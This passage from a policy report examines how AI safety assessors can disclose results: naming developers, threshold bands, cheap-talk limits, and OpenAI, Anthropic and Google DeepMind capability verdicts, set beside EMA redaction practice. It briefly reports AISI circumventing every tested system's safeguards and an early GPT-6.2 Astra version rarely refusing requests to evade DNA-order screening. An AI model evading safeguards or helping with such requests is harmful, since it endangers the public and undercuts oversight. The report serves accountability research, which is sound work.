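The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by contrast, names the companies it ranks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

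The assessment can name companies freely because it relies on public material and a voluntary survey. A company that refuses to take part still gets a grade. The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also took the top five places. That looks like unravelling, in which the weakest companies stay silent, but the grading contributes to the pattern because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more to credit. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the survey may have decided their order.

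Poor grades don't seem to have driven respondents away. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered the survey for the previous edition. But answering a survey about policies is much less demanding for a company than handing over its incident logs, and without such logs the reviewers can't tell how well a policy works in practice. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims, such as one that gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

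It is hard to see a consistent effect of repeated public grading on companies' behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. When all the leading companies weaken their pledges together, none of them falls much in a ranking. They might have retreated further without grading, but there is no ungraded group to compare them with.

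### Partial naming

An assessor can name the participants without linking them to their results. In the invented example, the assessor would list A, B, C and D in year 1 and A, B, C and E in year 2. Customers could then ask D why it left, which makes it harder for a company to leave quietly. The list also gives companies some credit for taking part. But D's 40% stays hidden while D remains, and the list makes it easier to work out which company an unnamed result belongs to.

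Naming a developer only after a delay gives it time to fix the fault and dispute the finding. OSHA's experience shows why the chance to dispute matters. According to JD Supra, employers complained that OSHA's press releases treated the first stage of a case as final, and that the government failed to issue updates when it withdrew a citation. The US Department of Labor later told its agencies to stop issuing releases at that stage except in extraordinary circumstances. Hibbard and colleagues also suggest making the first round of reports private to reduce hostility.

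AI models go out of date quickly, so a result published after a year may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. This makes the result easier for the developer to accept but less useful to a buyer.

A third option is to name only developers that miss a deadline to fix a fault. Software security already works in a similar way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security holes in widely used software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a hole before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced the affected company and product, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a hole. In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods could help with AI safeguards.

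A deadline gives the developer a reason to act before it gets bad publicity, while naming it immediately removes much of that incentive. A deadline works best for a specific fault, such as one known way around a filter or a failure to monitor certain accounts. If the demand were that nobody could get around a model's safeguards, every developer would fail, since AISI has got around the safeguards of every system it tested. The assessor also has to retest with new requests, or a developer could pass by blocking only the old ones.

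Suppose that in year 1 the assessor privately tells all four developers to get their failure rates below 25% by year 2. C, at 34%, misses the target, and the assessor names it. B, at 24%, meets the target and is not named, although its safeguards have got worse. D has withdrawn, so the assessor has no new result for it. The original agreement would have to count withdrawal as missing the target, or D could avoid being named by leaving.

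## Verdicts and bands in place of scores

In the last example, the assessor named C for missing a 25% target but didn't name B, which was at 24%. It published no failure rates, only whether a developer met the target. Developers report on their own models in much the same way when they announce whether a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A reader who learns only "below 25%" can't recover the exact figure, but may also miss that B is getting worse.

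### Verdicts, bands, ranges and bounds

Threshold verdicts and bands use fixed cutoffs that the assessor applies to every developer. A bound limits the figure on one side only, as in "at least 20%". A range has two ends, which the assessor chooses for each result.

A range can express uncertainty or hide a known figure. If the assessor sends B's model 100 harmful requests and it helps with 24, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Figures near the middle of that range are likelier than figures at the ends, and a test with 1,000 requests would narrow it to about 21–27%. But if the assessor has a reliable figure of 24% and publishes only the band "15% to under 25%", more testing wouldn't narrow the band, and its midpoint has no special meaning.

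A report should make clear which of the two it is giving, because a band has an exact boundary even when the measurement behind it is imprecise. With 24 failures in 100 requests and no other information about B, a report that puts the true rate "below 25%" has a little over a 40% chance of being wrong.

A range meant to hide a figure also shouldn't be centred on it. If the assessor always publishes the result plus or minus four points, anyone who reads "20% to 28%" can work out from the midpoint that the result was 24%. Bands fixed in advance avoid this.

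### What readers lose

Suppose the assessor uses three bands, with the line at 25% as the bottom of the highest one.

| Developer | True rate, year 1 | True rate, year 2 | Published band, year 1 | Published band, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 14% | 0 to under 15% | 0 to under 15% |
| B | 20% | 24% | 15 to under 25% | 15 to under 25% |
| C | 30% | 34% | 25% and above | 25% and above |
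| D | 40% | (has left) | 25% and above | (has left) |
| E | (not yet present) | 8% | (not yet present) | 0 to under 15% |

A, B and C all got worse by four points, but none of them changed band. The number of developers above the line fell from two to one only because D left. Readers also can't tell from the bands whether the average rose or fell, because the year 1 bands fit any average between about 16% and 60%, and the year 2 bands fit any between 10% and about 39%.

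Readers learn less from the published bands about B and C than about the other developers, even though B and C should worry them most. The published band doesn't show that B is one point below the line and will cross it in three months at its current pace. A developer at 16% that was improving would be in the same band. The top band has no useful upper limit, so C could go from 34% to 90% without any change in the report.

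The assessor could add how close the rate is to the line and which way it is moving, such as "below the line, within five points of it, and rising". Readers would then know that B's rate is between 20% and 25%, so B would lose some protection. The warning is probably worth that loss if crossing the line has serious consequences.

### What still leaks

A verdict can reveal a nearly exact figure when it changes. If the assessor tests B every month and its verdict changes from "below 25%" to "25% or above" in April, readers know that B's rate was close to 25% that spring. Someone who also knows how fast B's rate usually changes can estimate the rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Less frequent updates would make the date of the change less certain, but they would also delay the warning.

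Two assessors, or two reports by the same assessor, can reveal a confidential figure by using different dividing lines. If one report places B's year 2 rate above 22% and another places it below 25%, readers can narrow a ten-point band to three points. Each further line can halve the remaining range, so seven well-placed lines can locate any rate to within one percentage point. An assessor should use the same set of lines in all its publications and ask whether anyone else has tested the same models against a different set.

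Contributors can also learn about each other from a count without names. In year 2, the assessor reports that one developer is above the line. C knows it is that developer, so it learns that A, B and E are all below 25%.

### Choosing and moving the line

Readers learn very little from a line that every developer passes or that none does. The table below shows how many developers in the invented table would be above each of several lines.

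| Line | All contributors, year 1 to year 2 | A, B and C only, year 1 to year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 3 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 22% | 2 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 25% | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 32% | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 50% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |

Among all contributors, the count doesn't rise wherever the line is set. Among the three that stayed, the deterioration shows with a line at 12%, 22% or 32%, but not at 25%. An assessor can't know in advance which line will reveal a change, which is a good reason to use several bands rather than a single verdict.

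If the assessor moves the line after seeing the results, it can produce almost any verdict it likes. For example, raising the line from 25% to 35% in year 2 would let it announce that no developer is over the line. If the assessor has an honest reason to move the line, such as new evidence about how much failure is dangerous, it should publish the old and new lines together and apply both to at least one year's results.

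Developers can respond to a fixed line by stopping just below it. France has far more companies with 49 employees than with 50, because many labour rules start at 50. A developer could improve its safeguards until the failure rate reached 24% and then stop, or retest until it got a lucky result. A developer with a true failure rate of 27% has about a 29% chance of scoring below 25% on a test of 100 requests. Running the test three times and submitting the best result raises that chance to about 64%. The assessor can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring developers to report every attempt. Outsiders would struggle to notice results bunching below the line because there are so few developers.

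Keeping the test secret makes such gaming harder, but it can also make those being tested too cautious. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) studies regulators that test whether banks could survive a crisis, and finds that banks may avoid socially beneficial investments if they don't know how the regulator will judge them. An AI developer unsure of the threshold might likewise hold back a useful product that would have passed. An assessor can reduce this problem by publishing the threshold and the kind of test while keeping the individual requests secret.

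### Why an interested party can only be vague

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a vague statement can be believable when an exact one isn't. In their model, a sender knows a number and tells a receiver something about it. The receiver can't check, the sender faces no penalty for lying, and both know that the sender wants the receiver to believe something other than the truth.

Suppose a developer's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the developer wants customers to think it is 10 points lower than it is. If customers believed exact figures, a developer with a rate of 40% would claim 30%. If they learned to add 10 points, it would claim 20%. Customers therefore could not rely on any exact figure it gave.

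However, customers can believe the developer about whether its rate is above or below 70%. If they hear "below", they expect a rate of 35%, and if they hear "above", they expect 85%. A developer at exactly 70% wants them to believe 60%, which is 25 points from either figure, so it has no reason to prefer one answer. A developer with a lower rate does better by truthfully answering "below", and one with a higher rate does better by truthfully answering "above", because "below" would mislead customers by more than it wants.

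If the sender's loss grows with the square of the gap between what the receiver believes and what the sender would like, there is a simple formula. For a sender that wants to shift the receiver's belief by *b* points, the number of credible bands is at most the largest whole number *N* for which

*N* × (*N* − 1) < 50/*b*

A bias of 10 points allows two bands, and a bias of 5 points allows three, divided at about 53% and 87%. With a bias of 25 points or more, nothing the developer claims is credible. The lowest band is the widest because customers have most reason to distrust a claim that flatters the developer.

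This argument applies to a developer's unsupported statement about its own model. An assessor that has seen the evidence and has no stake in the result can credibly publish an exact figure, so its reason for using bands is confidentiality. A developer that can prove its result is in the position described earlier, where readers take silence as bad news. Fines for false statements also weaken the argument, because they discourage lying. Still, the theory suggests that readers should trust a developer's "well below the line" less than its "above the line".

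### When a regulator should hold back

A regulator may also want to be vague to protect the market. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, asked how much a regulator should publish after testing banks. Banks can insure one another against losses as long as nobody knows which of them will need the money. Publishing exact results can destroy these arrangements, an outcome economists call the Hirshleifer effect. But if people fear that the average bank is weak, they may refuse to deal with any bank unless the regulator publishes something.

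A simplified example shows why a cut-off can help. Suppose four banks are worth 130, 110, 90 and 50, and others will trade with a bank only if they expect it to be worth at least 100. The average is 95, so with no disclosure none of the four can trade. With full disclosure, only the first two can. If the regulator announces only that the first three passed and the fourth failed, the average among those that passed is 110 and all three can trade. If the weakest bank were worth 70 instead, the average would be 100 and all four could trade without any disclosure.

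In a 2015 version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner found that no disclosure was best in normal times and partial disclosure was best in bad times. The 2018 version gives conditions under which full disclosure, no disclosure or a single cut-off is best, and others under which the best rule uses several cut-offs or groups banks out of order of strength.

The argument carries over poorly to AI safety. The cut-off works because readers can't distinguish the bank worth 90 from the two stronger ones. A bank regulator may accept that to keep credit flowing, but an AI assessor has little reason to help a developer with weak safeguards pass for a better one. The parallel is closer if exact results would make developers stop sharing evidence, since a coarse verdict might then be the most readers can get. But that is a different problem from the one in the model, and the formal results don't show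 where to set the cut-off.

### OpenAI's verdicts on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI judges whether a model reaches a level called High or a more dangerous level, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

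OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts changed quickly in 2026. In July it judged GPT-5.6 to be below Critical because the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It published the wording of the threshold but no scores. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

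"Cannot rule out" expresses uncertainty, which depends on the amount of testing as well as the model. In the invented example, a developer that fails on 18 of 100 requests has a plausible range that reaches just above 25%, so a cautious assessor can't rule out that it is over the 25% line. With 180 failures in 1,000 requests, the assessor can rule that out. Readers therefore need to know how much testing was done so they can distinguish a dangerous model from one that nobody has tested properly.

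Readers did learn something useful from the August verdict because it had consequences. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. Many workloads were still paused on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Competitors could also learn from the announcement when Astra had approached the threshold, since OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

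The final verdict condenses evidence that points in different directions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether these results amount to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer. Readers can see that only because the company published the evidence with the verdict.

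### Scores beside an expert baseline

OpenAI gives more detail on biology. For its High level, which concerns help for a novice trying to make a known pathogen, it uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' performance. For three of the tests, the threshold is the 80th percentile of experts' scores. The fourth uses the experts' most common answer to each question.

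Astra refuses some questions because of its safety training, so its raw scores may understate how many it could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore also counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound.

| Test | Expert line | Astra's raw score | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
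| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four upper bounds are above the line, and OpenAI concludes that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. A reader given only that verdict would not see the bounds, or know that the result in the third row depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered the equivalent of 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Counting the refusals as wrong puts it well below the line, and counting them as right puts it above. Leaving them out gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above.

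The expert lines also differ in difficulty, so "better than human experts" can mean quite different things in neighbouring rows. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22.1%, so Astra's raw score is about 2.5 times the average but only 1.8 times the 80th percentile. The line for unpublished protocols comes from 12 people, so it depends heavily on two or three strong performers. The most common answer among a group of experts is usually better than a typical expert's own answer, which makes 80% a particularly demanding line.

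A comparison with experts makes a score easier to understand but hardly hides it. A reader who knows that the expert baseline is 31% and that a model scored 1.8 times that can work out that the model scored about 56%. The comparison hides the score only if the assessor keeps the baseline secret, and then readers can't judge how good the experts were.

Astra was below the line on all four current tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns help for an expert who is trying to create a new pathogen. OpenAI also gave the scores, so readers can see how far below the line it was. On one test Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600, which is fairly close but no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. On another it scored 0.40 against 0.60, up from 0.30. Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI set their lines partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it expects to change those lines.

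OpenAI was less open about self-improvement. In September, it described Astra's score of 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research, or 32 bugs solved, as below its indicative threshold for High, but didn't give the threshold in the text. Readers couldn't tell how close Astra was to the threshold, which could have been anywhere from one to nine more bugs away. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it was the company's first externally released model to do so for self-improvement, while its sibling Sol remained below.

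OpenAI also replaces its tests as models outgrow them. It is considering retiring two of the three High-level biology tests on which Astra passed the expert line, because they may have become too easy. Without them, the same model would be above the line on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other. OpenAI published results from two older Critical-level tests one last time before retiring them, so readers can at least compare the old and new tests on one model.

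For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported one biology exercise only as a verdict. It asked two experts to test whether the model would come up with new biological threats, and withheld the findings because they could be dangerous. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the experts' conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Another test, which measured how well the model could run a simulated laboratory, had no threshold yet, so OpenAI gave a description without a verdict.

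An unchanged verdict can also hide a change in safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were both rated High in biology, and the nonprofit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in capability over earlier models. But it also found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

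### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also provides for regular Risk Reports, with rules on redaction and external review, so the public now gets more than a verdict in a system card.

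Anthropic often indicates how confident it is in a verdict or roughly how far the model is from the threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It placed the model below CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but made this judgement "with some uncertainty". In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". These phrases help readers tell whether a model fell just short of a threshold or well short of it, though "not close" is a very wide band.

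Anthropic also based part of its assessment of Opus 5 on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions) it had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. This is reasonable for one model, but small differences can add up over a series. If an assessor treats any rise of up to four percentage points as "comparable", B could go from 20% to 40% in five steps without getting a worse verdict. Comparing each model with a fixed reference as well as its predecessor would prevent this.

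Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to dealing with near misses. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The April version adds lower levels for some risks, called Tracked Capability Levels. For each critical level, Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. In the invented table, an alert threshold of 22% would have flagged B.

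However, Google DeepMind may change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could be sensible if the original margin was too large, but it could also let the company raise the threshold to 26% so that B, at 24%, no longer triggers an alert. Readers can judge such a change only if the company publishes both thresholds and its reasons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

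Whether Google DeepMind accepts a risk can also depend on its competitors. If similarly capable models are already on the market with few protections, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. The verdict on a model could therefore change from unacceptable to acceptable because another company had released a dangerous one.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues argued that existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. Broadly, a developer should explain what threat a test relates to, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities,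 how the model and any human baseline performed, and how it drew its conclusion from the results.

A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Those reports predate STREAM, so their gaps show what was normal at the time rather than a failure to comply. The follow-up also notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. The public may therefore get much less detail than developers have already prepared for those bodies.

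The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer could meet every criterion and still leave out the line for a self-improvement test, as OpenAI did in the text of its September card. The same questions would work for other risks with few changes.

STREAM is meant for developers who publish their own results under their own names, and an assessor bound by confidentiality can't meet all of it. But much of it concerns the test rather than the developer. In the invented example, the assessor could publish the number of requests, how it graded the answers, how it chose the 25% line and when that line last changed, without revealing anything about B. It could also publish how many results were too close to the line for the test to show which side they belonged on, as long as that number didn't identify a single company.

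## Redacting trade secrets: the European medicines regulator's practice

Redaction removes only the marked passages, so readers get the rest of the document in full detail, including exact figures that banding would replace with ranges. The difficulty is deciding which passages to remove, because a company that redacts its own report can cut an embarrassing result and call it a trade secret unless someone else can reject the redaction.

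The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale across the European Union. Under its Policy 0070, companies propose redactions to their clinical trial reports and the agency decides which to allow. EMA adopted the policy in 2014 and published the first reports under it in October 2016.

### Trade secrets and CCI

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. California law has a similar test. If Developer D's engineers had described the design of its filter at a conference, the design would no longer be a trade secret, even if competitors valued it.

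Commercially confidential information (CCI) is a broader category than trade secrets. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) defines it by the harm that disclosure may do to a company's legitimate economic interest. The price a company pays a supplier could therefore qualify, even if competitors could learn no technique from it.

The word "legitimate" matters because publishing a bad result also harms a company. D would lose customers if they learned that its model had helped with 40% of harmful requests, but they would be leaving because of a true finding about the product's safety. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency considers that clinical data in general can't be CCI, though study reports may contain some in limited circumstances. An AI assessor that took the same view would publish failure rates and consider redactions mainly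 for details of how a safeguard works.

### How EMA reviews a redaction

The policy covers the overview and summary of the clinical evidence that a company submits, the reports on individual studies, and three appendices to each report, including the study's protocol. It doesn't cover the part of the application that describes how the company makes the medicine. The process has four steps:

1. While EMA is still assessing the medicine, it sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object to any of them.
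2. The company sends in the documents with its proposed redactions marked, and a table that justifies each proposed CCI redaction.
3. EMA accepts or rejects each of these and comments on how the company has protected patients' identities.
4. The company makes the changes and submits a final version. EMA aims to publish it within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the medicine.

According to LexBlog, a legal news site, EMA's guidance tells companies to mark the words, figures or sections of text they want redacted rather than entire pages, to point out what is innovative about the information, and to explain exactly how its disclosure would harm them. A company that is unsure can send EMA samples in advance and get an indication of the likely decision.

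In the published version, black boxes labelled "CCI" in red cover commercially confidential information, and light blue boxes labelled "PPD" in black cover protected personal data. EMA also publishes the company's anonymisation report, which explains how the company protected patients' identities and how much less useful this made the data.

The labels show the type of reason for a redaction, but not the company's argument for it. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) states that the agency doesn't publish its conclusions on proposed CCI redactions, and asks companies to leave the justification tables out of the final version. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether EMA was right to accept a particular redaction.

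A company that disagrees with EMA can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to block publication of the disputed passages in the meantime. If the company asks for a block, EMA publishes a version with the redactions the company wants, so that a dispute over one paragraph doesn't delay thousands of other pages. EMA replaces that version once the court has ruled on the request.

The policy also covers applications that companies withdraw, so a company can't avoid publication by giving up on a medicine. It can ask for a delay if it plans to resubmit. In the invented example, by contrast, D kept its later results out of the averages just by leaving.

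### The first year

EMA reported how many redactions companies proposed and how many it accepted between October 2016 and October 2017. A "procedure" here is one application, for example to sell a new medicine or to use an existing one for another disease.

| | Published | With proposed CCI redactions | With accepted CCI redactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedures | 54 | 28 (52%) | 19 (35%) |
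| Documents | 3,279 | 145 (4.4%) | 48 (1.5%) |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | not given | 134 (0.01%) |

Companies made 454 proposals, counting each item once per document. EMA accepted 109 of them (24%) and rejected 345. It could give more than one reason for a rejection, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Share of rejected proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficient justification | 216 | 63% |
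| Already in the public domain | 172 | 50% |
| No innovative feature | 61 | 18% |
| Public interest | 57 | 17% |
| Irrelevant justification | 50 | 14% |

Half of the redaction proposals that EMA rejected concerned information that was already public, which EMA took as a sign that companies don't routinely check whether it is. An AI assessor could catch many such claims with a search engine. EMA cited the public interest in only about one rejection in six, so it rarely had to weigh a company's secret against the public's need to know.

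The most common reason for rejection is harder to interpret, because a company with a real secret may have argued its case badly. The figures therefore don't establish that three-quarters of the claims were baseless. But if EMA had accepted every proposal, there would have been about four times as many redactions, and companies would probably have proposed more if they had known that EMA would refuse none.

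The accepted redactions mostly concerned how companies make and test their products and what they plan to do next. Of the 109, 39 covered the exact amounts of ingredients, 24 covered details of laboratory methods, 18 covered future development plans, 11 covered contracts with suppliers, and 5 covered how much a company had paid its volunteers.

An AI assessor could sort passages in the same way. Suppose its draft report on D contains the five statements below.

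| Passage | Likely decision under EMA's approach |
| --- | --- |
| The model helped with 40% of harmful requests. | Publish, because it is a test result |
| The filter scores requests by a method that D invented and has never described. | Redact the description of the method |
| The filter includes a tool that D named on its blog. | Publish, because it is already public |
| D will replace the filter in March. | Redact the date, because it is a future plan |
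| D pays an outside testing company $2 million a year. | Redact the amount, because it comes from a supplier contract |

D would probably most like to cut the first passage, where its case for redaction is weakest. The assessor may still have promised not to name D, but that promise covers only D's identity and doesn't make the 40% a trade secret.

### How redactions fail

A redaction can fail for technical reasons. In 2017 a company sent EMA a file with an unlocked redaction, so readers could see the text under the box. A member of the public told EMA the day after publication, and the agency took the documents down within hours. The medicine was a generic (a copy of an existing drug), and an assessment found a negligible risk that anyone would identify a patient. A competitor could copy a trade secret that was online for only a day.

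Readers can also sometimes work out what was redacted from the remaining text. If a report blacks out D's failure rate but prints the other three and the average, readers can find it by subtraction, as they could with the matched sample. The width of a redaction box can also be a clue, since a box that just fits "Meta" is too narrow for "Google DeepMind".

Publishing two redacted versions of the same document is riskier than publishing one, because a reader can use each to fill the gaps in the other. EMA and its Canadian counterpart, Health Canada, both publish trial reports, often on the same medicines. In a pilot scheme, only one of them reviews the shared documents, and both publish the result. The scheme is meant to avoid duplicated work, but it also keeps the two versions consistent. Frontier AI developers face the same risk when they publish one version of a safety document for California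 and another for the EU.

### The pause and the restart

Checking redactions takes staff. EMA planned to publish reports within 60 days of a medicine's approval, but in the first year it lacked the resources to do so. At the end of 2018 it suspended most publication because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic prolonged the suspension. During those years EMA published trial reports only on COVID-19 products.

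*Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), an EMA official's presentation to industry, gives 2022 figures for 46 COVID-19 procedures. Companies proposed redacting commercially confidential information (CCI) in seven of them, and EMA accepted some of the proposed redactions in three. Quigley also told companies that EMA did not expect to see any CCI in clinical documents.

EMA resumed publication for medicines with new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. In May 2025 it issued new guidance and widened the scope to all new medicines, new forms or strengths of existing ones, and major new uses, but left out generics and other close copies. According to EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025), companies can now temporarily redact interim results of studies that are still blinded, meaning those taking part don't know who is getting which treatment.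 An AI assessor could use temporary redactions for release dates and other plans that won't stay secret for long.

EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, compared with 5,817 documents from 73 procedures the year before. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 documents at 2.4 million pages. The annexes don't count CCI redactions, so readers can't tell from them whether EMA is still as strict as it was in the first year.

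An interruption of nearly five years would be much worse for AI than for medicines, because developers replace their models within months, while doctors may prescribe a drug for decades.

### What the 0.01% leaves out

The share of pages with CCI redactions, which EMA often quotes, is a poor measure of how much information readers lost. The same redactions affected one page in about 9,800, one document in 68 and more than one procedure in three. The average procedure had about 24,000 pages, and procedures with redactions had about seven redacted pages each. Those seven pages could contain very little of interest or the most important facts in the file. Similarly, an assessor that published 10,000 pages of test logs and redacted only the page with D's failure rate could report that it had redacted 0.01% of the pages.

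In the COVID-19 figures, the share of procedures with accepted redactions fell from 35% in the first year to 7%, but the share of pages with accepted redactions was 0.01% both times.

The figure also leaves out redactions of personal data, which removed far more of what readers could have used. In half of the first-year procedures, companies blacked out all the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients who died or suffered serious harm. In 11 procedures, they redacted side effects throughout the study reports. Dissatisfied users of the website complained about the anonymisation and the lack of data on individual patients. EMA comments on how companies anonymise their reports but doesn't formally approve the method. It has since told companies not to redact whole narratives by default.

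Companies redacted much more to protect patients' privacy, where EMA's control was weaker, than to protect trade secrets. Privacy is a good reason for caution, and the figures contain no evidence that companies hid trade secrets by labelling them as private. An AI assessor should still review every kind of redaction equally strictly, because a developer that can't redact a filter's design as a trade secret may try to redact it as a cybersecurity risk.

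Companies can also leave secrets out of the reports. Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that Stephen Bamford, of the drug company Janssen, recommended this as the safest course. If many companies followed that advice, the redaction rate is low partly because the reports contained fewer secrets to redact.

This does limited damage for EMA, since companies must still describe their manufacturing in the part of the application that the agency reads but doesn't publish under the policy. An AI assessor that asks for a single report and announces that it will publish it may never receive the sensitive details. It would do better to ask for both a report written for publication and a confidential technical file.

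The figure is hard to apply to AI mainly because trial results differ from engineering know-how. A competitor that reads that a drug lowered blood pressure still can't sell the drug, because patents usually protect it and, for some years, EU law stops makers of generics from relying on the original company's trial data. AI developers depend more on secrecy. A competitor that reads how a filter works, or how a developer trained a model to refuse, may be able to copy the method within weeks. A report on safeguards will therefore need more redaction than a trial report, and an assessor that cuts 5% of the pages isn't necessarily being too lenient with the developer.

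### The industry's case

The European drug industry's association, EFPIA (2024), wrote in comments on draft guidance that companies consider all manufacturing information commercially confidential, including analytical methods and a product's formulation. It asked EMA to exclude all manufacturing files from any future publication policy. It also argued that releasing a document to one person on request carries similar risks to publishing it, because there is little control over what that person does with it.

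Competitors read these documents. When EMA surveyed users of its clinical data website in 2017, 62% of the 131 who replied had ties to the industry, and one gave their reason for using it as "Competitor review, state of the art information gathering". In 2025 drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests for EMA documents, far more than academics, patients or journalists. This supports the industry's claim that rivals want the information, but not that every passage they want is a trade secret. Companies also used the website for the harmless purpose of learning how others had written and redacted their reports.

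EMA has made one exception to the secrecy of manufacturing files. In 2025 it published 209 documents on the COVID-19 vaccines Comirnaty and Spikevax, after consulting the companies about what to release. Some of the documents covered product quality and measurements of leftover DNA. Evidently, a regulator can publish a good deal even from a file full of engineering detail.

### The PTC Therapeutics ruling

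In January 2020 the EU's highest court ruled on whether companies could have whole reports treated as confidential. EMA had agreed in 2015 to release a study report on Translarna, a medicine made by PTC Therapeutics, with some passages redacted. A competitor had requested the report, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. The request fell under the EU's general law on access to documents, which is separate from Policy 0070, but it concerned the same kind of report that the policy covers.

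PTC argued that the law should presume the entire report to be confidential. Bore (2020) reports in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the Court on the case, surprised many observers by favouring such a presumption.

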